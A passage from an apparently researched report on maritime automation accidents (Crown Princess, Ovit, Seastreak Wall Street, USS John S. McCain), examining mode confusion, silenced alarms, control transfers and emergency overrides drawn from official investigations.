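The second officer knew the steering was unsettled, since he had been on the bridge throughout. He said he had asked the captain early on whether to go back to hand steering, and that the captain had said no. The NTSB could not confirm this from the bridge recording, much of which was hard to make out. If he remembered correctly, he had proposed the takeover at a much safer time, when the rates of turn were lower and three senior officers were beside him.

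### Fifty-two seconds at the wheel

The second officer switched off the trackpilot at 15:24:05. He meant to turn the wheel to starboard, against the swing, but turned it to port.

| Time | Wheel order | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 15:24:11 | 10° port | |
| 15:24:18 | 10° starboard | The fourth officer warns that the rudders are at 10° port |
| 15:24:26 | 30° port | The fourth officer repeats the warning |
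| 15:24:42 | 10° starboard | The relief captain, back on the bridge, calls for less speed |
| 15:24:45 | 30° starboard | The rudders are still to port |
| 15:24:49 | 35° port | The second officer orders zero engine revolutions |
| 15:24:50 | 45° port | |
| 15:24:57 | | The ship reaches its maximum heel, 24° to starboard |
| 15:25:00 | Centred | The captain orders the engines stopped |

The rudders moved at about 3° per second, much more slowly than the wheel. The second officer was ordering starboard rudder between 15:24:42 and 15:24:49, but in seven seconds the rudders could move only about 21°, which would have brought them from 30° port to about 9° port before he reversed the order. They stayed to port for about 40 seconds, while the rate of turn rose to 80° per minute.

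The ship's motion also misled him. *Crown Princess Vessel Dynamics*, a set of slides on the accident, explains that port rudder immediately tips the ship slightly to port. Some seconds later, the ship begins to turn and slide sideways, which tips it much more strongly to starboard. Each time he turned the wheel to port, the starboard heel slowed for a moment, as if the correction were working, and then got worse.

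Reducing speed would have helped, but the captain had earlier passed control of the engines to the engine room. The second officer had full authority over the ship but could not control its engines directly, so his order for zero revolutions did not take effect at once.

### Did the officer simply err?

Six days after the accident, the president of Princess Cruises attributed it to "human error" and announced personnel changes, according to Professional Mariner's *Sharp roll by new cruise ship injures over 200 passengers*. The company did not discipline the captain. In 2008 it still called the accident an "isolated incident", according to Travel Weekly's *NTSB: Officer's action caused Crown Princess accident*.

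There is a good case for this view, since the NTSB named the second officer's wheel commands as the probable cause. He should have centred the wheel and slowed down, and a colleague beside him was reading out the rudder angle. Opacity may explain why the swing surprised him, but it does not explain why he turned left when he meant to turn right. The investigators could not determine whether his hand slipped on that first turn or he misread the situation.

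The NTSB also found that no deficiency in his training or background could explain his steering. This seems to conflict with its later remark that he lacked emergency ship-handling skills. He had taken a three-day NACOS course in 2004. His previous ship had the system but operated in Alaskan waters, where the crew mostly steered by hand. He told investigators that he had not used an integrated navigation system until he joined the *Crown Princess*, 11 days before the accident. The manufacturer's standard four-day course included a simulated system failure only if time allowed. His preparation may have been normal for an officer of his rank, which would suggest that such officers were inadequately prepared.

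His seniors had far more experience but also misunderstood the system. The NTSB listed their trackpilot settings, and their departure from the bridge before the heading had settled, as contributing causes. *Human Factors and Crew Issues*, a presentation by the NTSB's Office of Marine Safety, attributes their mistakes with the settings to not understanding parts of the system's logic. The captain had taken his training course in 1997.

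The accident was less isolated than the company said. The NTSB reviewed 13 accidents and incidents on large cruise ships with integrated navigation systems. In 1994 a ship turned sharply when an officer switched from heading mode to track mode, unaware that the ship first had to be within 5° of the new course. It was 24° away, and 13 people suffered minor injuries. In 1999 a system accepted a rudder limit beyond the ship's permitted maximum and then commanded a sharp turn. Five of the 13 cases were purely technical failures. The review did not count uneventful voyages, so it gives no accident rate, but it shows that similar equipment had surprised other trained officers.

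The second officer's steering was the immediate cause of the heel, but a more skilful replacement would have taken over the same unstable ship. This matters for any safety case that relies on a person's power to override automation, which the 2026 code for autonomous ships provides for. On the *Crown Princess* the override worked instantly, but it also removed the trackpilot's 10° rudder limit, so the second officer could use up to 35°. It did not remove the effect of the shallow water, which, as the Office of Marine Safety's *M/V Crown Princess Engineering Factors* notes, affects hand steering as well as the autopilot.

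The NTSB thought that disengaging the trackpilot was right, provided that the officer also slowed down. But being able to override the automation protects people only if the person taking over can see what it is doing and has practised taking over. Better information would have helped most at the start, by giving the captain a reason to slow down before anyone needed to intervene. By 15:24 practice mattered more, because an officer trained to centre the wheel and reduce speed could have done both without knowing why the ship was swinging.

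### What changed afterwards

SAM Electronics added alarms based on Kruger's two thresholds, along with warnings for rudder limits that were too high or too low. The update was optional for shipowners and available only for the newest generation of NACOS. The company also added shallow-water effects to its courses, which had never covered them because it assumed that every navigating officer knew about them. Princess Cruises told its officers to stop using the trackpilot until everyone on watch understood it. It later instructed captains to stay on the bridge after departure, or leave a deputy there, until the ship and the watch had settled.

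The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to propose that the IMO make training in integrated navigation systems compulsory. The Coast Guard had rejected a similar recommendation after the *Royal Majesty* grounding because it considered existing standards sufficient. NTSB board member Deborah Hersman voted against the new version because she thought it was too weak. She pointed out that all three officers had already taken a course, and argued that a requirement without proficiency tests or refresher training would not prevent a similar accident. The 2010 amendments to the STCW convention led Britain to require a general ECDIS course, which Solent University's *STCW Manila Amendments* describes, but knowing how to use ECDIS does not teach an officer to adjust an autopilot.

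Only one recommendation dealt directly with the skills needed for a takeover. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2008), the NTSB asked the Cruise Lines International Association to urge its members to train officers in emergency ship handling. Two of the five board members, including the chairman, voted against that part.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2008), the NTSB asked the two main manufacturers to work with ship operators to collect data on mistakes in using their systems. Until then, both manufacturers had looked mainly for malfunctions when they heard of an incident, so they could easily miss a confusing display that was working as designed.

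The NTSB also wanted voyage data recorders, the ships' equivalent of flight recorders, to store the angle of heel. The sensor on the *Crown Princess* measured only up to 15°, so investigators had to work out the 24° heel from shadows and the horizon in video images. The IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) covered recorders installed from July 2014, and the matching technical standard from the IEC (2013), an international standards body, added rolling motion to the data they store. The IMO dealt separately with electronic inclinometers, the instruments that measure heel. According to a supplier's page, Alphatron Marine's *Inclinometer precision that keeps you steady*, these became compulsory in January 2026 on new container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tons and above. The requirement does not cover cruise ships.

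## Ovit, 2013: an electronic chart that accepted an unsafe route

The chemical tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank, a charted shoal in the Dover Strait, at 04:34 UTC on 18 September 2013. Its route ran straight over the shoal. The crew had planned and followed this route on an electronic chart system (ECDIS) with unsuitable settings, whereas the officers of the *Crown Princess* had misjudged the settings of an autopilot.

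The *Ovit* was carrying 9,500 tonnes of vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi, Italy, with 14 people on board. It sat on the bank for just under three hours, then floated off on the rising tide. The grounding caused no injuries or pollution and damaged only the hull coating. There were no paper charts on board, so investigators from the United Kingdom's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined the ECDIS setting by setting. They reported their findings in *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014).

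### A route that nobody approved

The second officer was the ship's navigator, but he expected to leave in Hamburg a few days before the voyage. The master therefore gave the planning to the third officer, who was due to replace the second officer. The crew change did not happen, so the second officer stayed on board and kept the title of navigator while the third officer did the work. The two never held a handover.

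The third officer was on his first contract as an officer. He planned the route without guidance and checked it by scrolling along it on the screen, zooming in on each leg. He ticked "no" beside the question about routing hazards on the planning checklist. Neither the second officer nor the master checked the plan, although the company's procedures required the master to assess it with the officers.

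A route on an electronic chart looks the same whether or not a master has approved it. The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30 without looking at the route ahead. For the next two hours he sat in front of the ECDIS and the radar, using the ECDIS only to check whether the ship was on its planned route.

### How an ECDIS checks a route

An ECDIS can check a route at two stages. Before departure, it searches the chart within a user-chosen distance on either side of each leg and lists the dangers it finds. During the voyage, it searches a zone ahead of the ship and gives an alarm if the zone touches a danger. The international performance standard requires only an "indication" when a route is planned across unsafe water, but an audible alarm when the ship approaches such water.

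Both checks depend on the safety contour, the depth line the system treats as the boundary between safe and unsafe water. Soundings shallower than a related setting, the safety depth, appear in bold. On the *Ovit*'s Maris 900 system, the safety depth also triggered a grounding alarm. The cross-track limit is the distance the ship can stray from its route before an alarm goes off. The look-ahead zone is a wedge in front of the bow that the user defines by an angle and a time. At 12 knots, a 15-minute zone reaches three miles ahead.

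| Feature | On the *Ovit* | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | 30 metres, the factory default | Crossing it was routine |
| Cross-track limit | Zero | Any deviation counted as an alarm |
| Look-ahead zone | 15 minutes, with the display of dangers set to "never" | Almost certainly no safety contour alarm |
| Chart | Scale of 1:350,000 | Too little detail for coastal waters |
| Automatic chart selection | Off | A 1:45,000 chart on board stayed unused |
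| Loudspeaker | No signal from the computer | Every ECDIS alarm was silent |

The look-ahead setting is an example of a hidden state. According to MAIB, choosing "never" should have affected only whether the screen highlighted dangers. It almost certainly also disabled the audible alarm, which international rules require. An officer who only wanted a less cluttered chart could have disabled the alarm without knowing.

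The officers knew that the loudspeaker was silent but had not reported it. The investigators could not tell whether it had ever worked. The installer had certified the whole system in 2011, but someone might have changed the configuration since. An oil industry inspection ten days before the grounding missed the fault and described the ship's passage plan as well prepared.

### Choosing a safety contour

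The company's manual gave a formula for the safety contour: add the ship's draught to its squat, then multiply by 1.5. For the *Ovit* this gives

(7.9 + 1.0) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres.

The chart had no contour at 13.35 metres. An ECDIS in this position moves to the next deeper contour available, which was 20 metres.

Suppose a chart has depth contours only at 10, 20 and 30 metres. Allowing for squat, the bottom of the *Ovit* was 8.9 metres below the surface. The table shows how much water the ship would have beneath it at each contour, ignoring the tide.

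| Depth entered | Contour used | Water under the ship at that line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 10 metres | 1.1 metres |
| 13.35 metres | 20 metres | 11.1 metres |
| 30 metres | 30 metres | 21.1 metres |

The company's formula calls for a margin of 4.45 metres, and none of the depth lines gives a margin close to that. The 20-metre line is safe, and its extra margin causes few problems in open water. But in a port approach 15 metres deep, the system would treat the whole channel as unsafe, and the contour would no longer help the officer tell safe water from unsafe. Entering 10 metres would make the channel look usable again, but with only a quarter of the margin the company wanted.

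In the Dover Strait, though, the 20-metre contour would have worked well. In MAIB's simulator reconstruction, the *Ovit* crossed the 30-metre contour at 04:17 and passed over a charted depth of 13 metres at 04:27, so it must have crossed the 20-metre contour in between. A working 15-minute look-ahead would have raised the alarm by 04:12 at the latest, 22 minutes before the grounding. The 30-metre setting would have raised it even earlier, but officers learn to ignore a contour they cross routinely, and the ship had already crossed that one without harm at 02:51.

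### Nineteen minutes aground

The crew could also have detected the danger by sight. Lit buoys marked the bank, and in the reconstruction they became visible at five miles, about 25 minutes before the grounding. A deck cadet on lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but did not identify or report them.

The coastguard at Dover had a separate warning system. At 04:11 the *Ovit*'s projected path entered an alert zone around the bank, an alarm sounded in the operations room, and the ship's symbol flashed red. The operator was an unsupervised trainee, busy on the radio with another vessel. The trainee could choose "acknowledge", which would have silenced the alarm until the ship itself entered the zone, or "authorise", which cancelled the alert and was meant for ships that could safely cross the bank. The trainee chose "authorise", and the symbol turned black again, as it would have if someone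 had judged the crossing safe.

The ship stopped at 04:34, and the chief officer did not realise why. Three minutes later an engineering alarm sounded, and he concluded that the machinery had failed. He called the master, who stayed in his cabin. At 04:43 the second engineer reported that one of the propulsion units was available. The chief officer set it to drive ahead. When the ship did not move, he took this as more evidence of an engine problem.

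At 04:49 the coastguard asked him whether he might be on the Varne Bank. He replied that he had an engine breakdown and that there was about 10 metres of water under the ship. Around 04:53 he zoomed in on the ECDIS, saw the shallow water and realised the ship was aground. It had taken him 19 minutes to realise this, and he took another 14 to tell the coastguard that the ship might be aground.

A photograph of the ECDIS taken while the ship was on the bank shows an active "Grounding alert". The ECDIS made no sound, so the alarm he heard came from the machinery, which may have helped convince him of the wrong explanation.

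### How a full display can be opaque

The *Ovit*'s ECDIS displayed nearly all the information the officers needed. Its route-check page showed at the top that the route was unsafe and listed many potential hazards, including grounding on the Varne Bank. Lower down, the page also showed the words "no alarms", which referred to incoming data from the ship's sensors. When investigators showed them the page, the deck officers took "no alarms" to mean that the route had no hazards.

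Similarly, the safety contour was one of several depth settings on a page that gave it no special emphasis, even though some of the others only changed the colours on the chart.

Other warnings had lost their value through repetition. The system log contained many cross-track alarms, as expected with the limit set to zero, since no ship stays exactly on a line. Because the alarm went off for deviations of a few metres, it could not alert the crew to a deviation of a mile. The screen also showed vertical "jail bars", which warn that the chart is too coarse for the scale in use and may leave out important detail. The chief officer could hardly have missed them, but did not recognise what they meant.

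As on the *Royal Majesty*, the warnings were available but not observable, this time because they appeared among many others that looked equally important.

### How other crews use ECDIS

The grounding of the *Ovit* was the third in which MAIB had identified poor use of an ECDIS as a cause. In 2016 the cargo ship *Muros* grounded on Haisborough Sand, off the English coast, after an officer had revised its route without a proper check. gCaptain (2017) reported that the crew had overlooked, disabled or ignored the safeguards. MAIB then joined its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, to find out whether ordinary voyages resembled those in the accidents they had investigated.

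MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) is based on interviews with 155 users and observations of voyages on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. The users valued ECDIS mainly because it shows the ship's position continuously, which saved them from plotting it by hand and gave them more time to watch the traffic. Nearly all the masters of paperless ships said they would not go back to paper charts.

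The automated warnings were much less popular. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, the full text of the study, describes users who left alarm limits unset, muted alarms or physically disabled the sounders, particularly because the alarms distracted them in pilotage waters. Route checks produced so many alerts that some planners skipped the checks and relied on inspecting the route by eye, as the *Ovit*'s third officer had. Others ran the check but found it easy to miss a critical alert among the minor ones. Some planners did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth.

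The study contrasts paper charts, which look the same to everyone, with ECDIS, where "what you get is what you set". Yet many users were reluctant to change settings, and some feared that they would be unable to restore the old ones. This reluctance may help to explain why accident reports show silent alarms on passages through open and coastal waters, which the study found puzzling because alarms are less frequent there and crews have less reason to disable them. A crew that silences the system in harbour may leave it silent because they are wary of changing its settings again.

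Interviews and observations are better for showing how such habits develop than for measuring how common they are. In *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies, Hilduberg and Moll, wrote that "most operators" disabled alarms or ignored alerts. The study was qualitative and its ships all sailed in European waters, so "most" should not be read as an estimate for the world fleet. A 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club, quoted in the study, provides some support. In it, 45 per cent of respondents, and 60 per cent of the third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

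The study made no formal recommendations, but it concluded that ECDIS equipment and its depth data fell well below the standard needed to automate navigation further. ECDIS relies heavily on people to adjust it and make up for its limits, yet the officers who are supposed to take over when it fails are losing the skills they learned on paper charts, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

### Better depth data

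Hydrographic offices often hold far more depth measurements than their charts show as contours. The International Hydrographic Organization's S-102 data format can supply these measurements as a fine grid. An ECDIS could then draw a safety contour at 13.35 metres instead of using the 20-metre contour, and with tidal data it could move that line as the water rose and fell.

S-102 belongs to a new family of chart standards, S-100. The IMO's revised ECDIS standard of 2022 allows ships to install S-100 systems from 1 January 2026 and requires all newly installed systems to support S-100 from 1 January 2029. Older systems can remain in service, so the change will take years to reach much of the fleet. S-102 grids also depend on good surveys, which many parts of the world lack. DMAIB adds that the volume of data could overwhelm the equipment or its users.

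The new charts would make it easier to choose between two bad contours, but the *Ovit*'s officers never made that choice. They had left the factory setting in place on a system that could not sound an alarm.

### Fewer alerts and more familiar screens

The IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) aims to bring order to the bridge's many alarms by ranking alerts as emergency alarms, alarms, warnings or cautions. An alarm calls for immediate action, a warning concerns something that could become dangerous, and a caution needs no acknowledgement. A central display lists the alerts by priority. If an officer silences an alarm without acknowledging it, the sound normally returns after 30 seconds. An unacknowledged warning repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes.

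Alerts about collision or grounding sound only at the equipment that generated them, where the officer can see the radar or chart needed to judge them. Under the standard, an explanation of any alert should also be available on request. This would be at least as useful in AI systems that advise on routes and avoiding collisions.

The IMO recommended the standard for central alert systems installed from July 2014, ten months after the *Ovit* grounded. Such a system might have made the grounding alert stand out on the *Ovit*. But ranking alerts does not correct the limits that trigger them, so a cross-track limit of zero would still have produced a stream of alarms. A central display also cannot rank an alarm that someone has switched off at its source.

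There is little direct evidence on whether the standard helps. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for Lloyd's Register, which classifies ships, draws on the views of 65 watchkeepers, visits to 15 ships, and recordings of bridge alarms on two modern sister ships that fully complied with the standard. Because both ships complied, comparing them cannot show how many alarms the standard prevented. The report's foreword attributes the burden to "many individual alarm requirements being assembled together", which is a problem even when each requirement makes sense alone.

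The IMO has also tried to make equipment from different manufacturers more alike. The original proposal, S-mode, was for a standard interface that an officer could select on any ship, alongside the manufacturer's own. CIRM, the trade body for marine electronics companies, opposed full standardisation, arguing in *S-MODE* that designing an interface by committee would harm innovation and ignore users' preferences. The IMO's 2019 guidelines are much more modest. They standardise terms, symbols and the grouping of information, and IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2021) supports them with test methods for bridge displays.

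Common terms across manufacturers should help a little. One officer in the MAIB and DMAIB study could not find "guard zone" in the manual because the manufacturer called it "lookahead". But few officers in the study complained that moving between systems was difficult, perhaps because they seldom did it. The *Ovit*'s officers had trained on the model they used, so an unfamiliar layout was probably not their main problem.

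More recent sources suggest that the old difficulties persist. The Honourable Company of Master Mariners' *ECDIS challenges for the navigator* (2023) still describes a lack of standardisation between manufacturers. A survey, *From Paper to Digital* (2025), found that most respondents thought ECDIS improved safety, but it reported insufficient training and inconsistent use of the safety contour. As a survey of opinion, it cannot show whether groundings have become rarer.

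### Would better training suffice?

Much of what went wrong on the *Ovit* was poor seamanship. The officers would have found the bank if they had checked the route carefully or kept a careful lookout. They had set no alarm depth on the echo sounder and had switched off the bridge watch alarm, which checks that the officer on duty is alert. The company's written procedures covered most of this. A competent crew might not have needed a better ECDIS.

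Training makes a difference. The MAIB and DMAIB study found expert users, mostly in cruise and tanker companies that trained their officers extensively. After the study appeared, AMSA, the Australian regulator, told companies in its *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (2021) that they had a primary role in ensuring crews received suitable training.

Every deck officer on the *Ovit* had taken a general ECDIS course and a course on the Maris 900 from a manufacturer-authorised provider. MAIB concluded that this training was ineffective, insufficient or both. The master had been embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers and learned little. After three months on board, he still relied on them to operate the system.

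A better course could have taught him what the safety contour was for, but it would have been less likely to teach him that a display option disabled a compulsory alarm, because the option was not supposed to do that. MAIB's chief inspector, Steve Clinch, wrote that training and company culture "can only go so far" while people can run systems with key safety features disabled. MAIB therefore asked the manufacturer to make the safety contour more prominent and to make its alarm meet the international standard.

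The ship's operator hired an outside firm to audit navigation on its ships, and switched to computer-based training to familiarise its officers with particular ECDIS models. The users DMAIB and its British partner later interviewed generally preferred to learn on the equipment with an instructor present. They often found e-learning ineffective, partly because connections on board were poor and partly because they had to complete it while on leave.

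## Seastreak Wall Street, 2013, and USS John S. McCain, 2017: control passed between bridge stations

Every officer on the *Ovit* knew which controls were steering the ship. But many bridges have several sets of controls, and crews transfer control between them as the work changes. A captain coming alongside a pier, for example, may move from the centre of the bridge to a station at the side with a better view. After each transfer, one set of levers no longer works, so the crew needs to know which station has control.

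In two American accidents, crews misunderstood which bridge station had control. The captain of the ferry *Seastreak Wall Street* thought that control had not transferred between stations when it had. On the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, steering control moved to another station without anyone noticing, and the crew concluded that the steering had broken down.

### A ferry with two control modes

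The *Seastreak Wall Street* was a 40-metre catamaran that carried commuters between New Jersey and Manhattan. On the morning of 9 January 2013 it hit Pier 11 on the East River at about 12 knots, with 331 people on board. The impact injured 80 of them, four seriously. One man fell down a stairwell, broke his neck and spent more than five weeks in hospital. Investigators tested the propulsion and steering controls for several days afterwards and found no fault, according to NTSB's *Allision of the Passenger Vessel Seastreak Wall Street with Pier 11* (2014). (An allision is a ship striking a fixed object.)

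Six months earlier, the owner had replaced the ferry's waterjets with controllable-pitch propellers, whose blades can twist on their hub. At one angle the blades push the ship ahead and at another they pull it astern, while the shaft keeps turning in the same direction. The captain therefore had to control both the engine speed and the blade angle, called the pitch, on each side of the ferry.

In combinator mode, the normal setting, one lever controlled both engine speed and propeller pitch. In backup mode, the lever controlled only engine speed, and the captain set the pitch with pushbuttons. The system switched to backup mode automatically if the normal controls failed, but the captain could also select it.

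| Lever movement | Combinator mode | Backup mode, with the blades set to push ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The engine speeds up and the pitch increases ahead: the ferry accelerates | The engine speeds up and the pitch stays the same: the ferry accelerates |
| To zero | The engine idles and the pitch goes to zero: the thrust stops | The engine idles and the pitch stays the same: some forward thrust remains |
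| Astern | The engine speeds up and the pitch reverses: the ferry brakes | The engine speeds up and the pitch stays the same: the ferry accelerates |

The two modes feel much alike while a ferry is under way, because pushing the levers forward speeds it up in both. The dangerous difference appears only when the captain tries to brake, which on this route usually happened close to a pier.

### The last minute before the pier

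Near the Verrazano-Narrows Bridge, the captain felt a slight vibration and suspected debris around a propeller. He switched both sides to backup mode, adjusted the pitch to see whether the vibration changed, and decided it was harmless. He told investigators that he then went back to combinator mode, but the NTSB concluded that he had not.

The evidence that the ferry was in backup mode is indirect, because it had no voyage data recorder and its control system did not log faults. But the engine monitors recorded speed and torque once a minute. In combinator mode, each lever position sets a fixed engine speed and propeller pitch, so speed and torque rise and fall together. At about 08:27 the torque rose while the engine speed fell, which could not happen in that mode. The data stayed inconsistent with combinator mode until the ferry slowed for the pier. An intermittent fault that left no trace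 is hard to rule out completely, but backup mode explains both the engine data and what the ferry did next.

The captain began slowing the ferry about 640 metres from the pier, 90 seconds before the impact. He walked from the centre station to the starboard one, pressed its "In Command" button to transfer control there, and pulled a lever astern. The ferry's AIS broadcasts show that its speed had fallen to 9 knots at 08:40:10 but had risen to about 14 knots eight seconds later.

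He pressed the button again and pulled both levers fully astern. When that failed, he thought control must have stayed at the centre station. He went back there, tried astern again, then returned to the starboard station. The ferry hit the pier at 08:40:58. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the transfer had worked, and pulling the levers astern had driven the ferry forward.

The captain's diagnosis was wrong but understandable. About a month after the refit, another captain had tried to transfer control with the levers at 40 per cent, failed, and had to break off a docking. The captain knew about this, so when the ferry did not slow down just after he had changed stations, a failed transfer was the obvious explanation. The change of mode had happened 13 minutes earlier.

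He also had very little time to think of another. The system allowed 15 seconds to complete a transfer. At 12 knots, the ferry would cover about 93 metres in that time, more than twice its length. The captain had routinely changed stations at this point for months without trouble, but doing so left no room to recover if anything went wrong.

### Ambiguous signals and a mate without a task

To transfer control to a new station, the captain had to set its levers to within 10 per cent of those at the old one and press "In Command". A steady light in the button confirmed the transfer. If the levers did not match, the light flashed and an intermittent alert sounded.

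The alert stopped when the levers matched, but it also stopped after about 15 seconds if they did not, leaving control at the old station. A captain watching the pier could not tell from the silence whether he had control or the transfer had timed out. The light showed which had happened, but it was hard to pick out. Each side of the panel had 15 buttons of the same shape and colour, 11 of them in use, with identical small red lamps. Three lamps on each side were already lit in normal operation.

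Backup mode had a separate alarm, a steady tone that sounded until the operator reset it. After the reset, no sound indicated that the mode was still on. The captain remembered hearing an alert during the approach but could not say which one or when.

A second qualified person, the mate, was on the bridge with the captain. The mate was the ferry's second in command and was about to leave to handle the mooring lines when the captain said that he "had a problem". The mate stayed but had no assigned role in what followed. Company procedures did not require the captain to confirm a transfer of control with him, or to complete it at any particular distance from the pier. The operating manual still described the old waterjets.

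The NTSB suggested that the mate could have gone to the centre station and read out the lever settings, applied astern propulsion, or pressed the emergency stop buttons for the engines. Using the levers to apply astern propulsion would have failed for the same reason as the captain's attempt. Stopping the engines would have removed the forward thrust regardless of the mode or which station was in command. The centre station was the only one on the bridge with those buttons, so standing by them during an approach would have been a sensible job for the mate.

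After the accident, Seastreak began requiring a second qualified person on the bridge whenever passengers were aboard, with exceptions for emergencies and for speeds of 8 to 12 knots with no other hazards present. The second person may also leave within 200 yards of the dock if the captain has already confirmed the transfer of control. At 12 knots, this is only 30 seconds from the pier, but the captain must check the transfer before losing the help.

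The NTSB asked the manufacturer of the controls, Scana Mar-El, to add clear displays and sounds to new and existing systems to remind operators when backup mode was on. It also asked the Coast Guard to set human-factors standards for critical controls on US ships, including a clear indication of the active mode.

### Five minutes in the Singapore Strait

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the westbound lane of the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. The damage to the destroyer exceeded $100 million, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

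In 2016 the *McCain* received the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, built by Northrop Grumman. The system kept a steering wheel but replaced the physical throttles with touch screens. Two sailors could sit side by side at its main console, one at the helm and the other at a station called the lee helm. The crew used on-screen menus to assign control of the steering and each of the two propeller shafts separately, so one sailor could steer while the other controlled the speed. Other stations could also take the steering, including After Steering, a compartment near the stern for use in emergencies.

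At about 05:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the helmsman to keep the wheel and the lee helmsman to take the throttles. The times and courses below come from the US Navy's 2017 report on the collision.

| Time | Event | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | The commanding officer orders steering and speed control split | 230° |
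| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm, and the rudders go to the centre | |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the port shaft | |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering to the officer in charge of the watch; the tanker is about 530 metres away | 228.7° |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the starboard shaft, without matching the two throttles | 216.1° |
| 05:22:07 | After an order to slow down, only the port shaft slows | |
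| 05:23:00 | An officer orders the rudder to the right; the tanker is about 340 metres away | 194.5° |
| 05:23:01 | After Steering takes control of steering | |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back | |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles | 182.8° |
| 05:23:27 | After Steering takes control again | |
| 05:23:44 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer's port side | |

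The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter a current. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudders centred and the ship began a gentle turn to the left, off its course.

Unlinked throttles then made the turn much worse. The *McCain*'s two throttles were normally linked, or "ganged" in Navy terms, so that moving one on the screen moved the other. According to a 2019 ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues, a supervisor, the boatswain's mate of the watch, transferred control of the port shaft but broke off to announce the loss of steering over the ship's intercom. The starboard shaft followed more than a minute later, and by then the throttles were working independently. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them again, but the recorded data showed that they stayed separate.

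When the order came to slow to 10 knots, he therefore slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept turning at 87 revolutions per minute while the port one dropped to 44, pushing the bow to the left. The Navy's figures give the ship's average rate of turn before and after:

05:21:00 to 05:22:04: (228.7 − 216.1) ÷ 64 = 0.20° per second

05:22:04 to 05:23:00: (216.1 − 194.5) ÷ 56 = 0.39° per second.

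The ship's rate of turn roughly doubled while the rudders were still centred. The commanding officer later recalled staring at a rudder indicator that read zero while his ship swung left. He and his second in command kept looking for a fault in the steering, though the steering was not causing the faster turn.

The final error came when the sailor in After Steering took control without first checking the rudder position set on his console. It was set to 33 degrees left, so the rudders briefly moved the wrong way. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the official reports, places this at the second takeover, about half a minute before the collision. Right rudder then stopped the turn, but the destroyer was already across the tanker's path.

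### The safeguard that backup manual mode removed

In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering could move between stations only if a sailor at one requested the transfer and a sailor at the other acknowledged it. Miller and colleagues explain that in backup manual mode, the software automatically offered control to every other steering station, and a sailor at any of them could take it without anyone else's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer without waiting for a reply if an attack destroyed the bridge.

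The commanding officer had ordered backup manual mode at 04:36, as the ship approached crowded waters. He no longer trusted the automation. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. Most of the alerts were about steering, and most were quickly cleared. According to Soule, he told investigators that backup manual gave a "more direct form of communication" with the steering gear and that other captains preferred it too. The Navy's written guidance named computer-assisted steering as the normal mode, but crews on similar destroyers commonly used the backup.

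This was what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, brought on by false alarms. The commanding officer meant to remove automated functions he considered unreliable, but doing so also removed the two-person check. The Navy had not made that risk clear to him.

Nobody has established who transferred steering control. The three sailors at the console all denied touching anything that could have done it, and the system's logs showed no malfunction. The PassageMaker article *NTSB Report: McCain Collision*, which reproduces the investigators' findings, says the transfer was likely initiated from the lee helm.

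Each sailor's screen did name the station in control of steering, but in a small box, in green text slightly larger than the 12-point type of an ordinary document. As with the letters "DR" on the *Royal Majesty*, the information was available but not observable. The US Navy criticised the officers for failing to question the helmsman's report, but the ship had had so many recent steering alerts, including false alarms, that another steering fault must have sounded plausible.

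### The emergency override

The helm and After Steering each had a large red button marked "emergency override to manual". Pressing it transferred steering control to that station from any other. The NTSB concluded that if the crew had pressed the button on the main console when the helmsman first lost steering, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision.

Pressing the button was the first step in the ship's written procedure for a loss of steering. Soule reports two reasons why the crew did not press it. The helmsman thought the button would send steering to After Steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, told him to go to the next step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been in that mode until 05:20:39. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that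 the transfer to the lee helm had also switched the system to computer-assisted steering.

Accounts differ on whether anyone on the bridge later pressed the button. Professional Mariner reports that nobody did. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor pressed it within seconds of After Steering taking control, believing this would help the sailors there, but it took the steering away from them. The Navy's timeline fits the second account better, since it shows the helm regaining control in backup manual mode at 05:23:16.

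Pressing the *McCain*'s button would have helped, whereas the takeover on the *Crown Princess* made matters worse. The crew could have used the button without understanding the fault, but they needed to know which station would gain control. A label such as "take steering here" would have made this clear.

A crew may use the override correctly but too late. As the cargo ship *BBC Africa* left the Houston Ship Channel in August 2023, the crew transferred steering from the side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard to port. The chief officer pressed the transfer button several more times. After about a minute the master regained control of the rudder with the emergency override, but the ship still hit a moored bulk carrier, MarineLink reported. This time the equipment had failed, because of a faulty micro-switch. The crew of the *McCain* and the chief officer of the *BBC Africa*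 faced different problems, but in both cases the quickest remedy was to use the override before looking for the cause.

### Whose failure was it?

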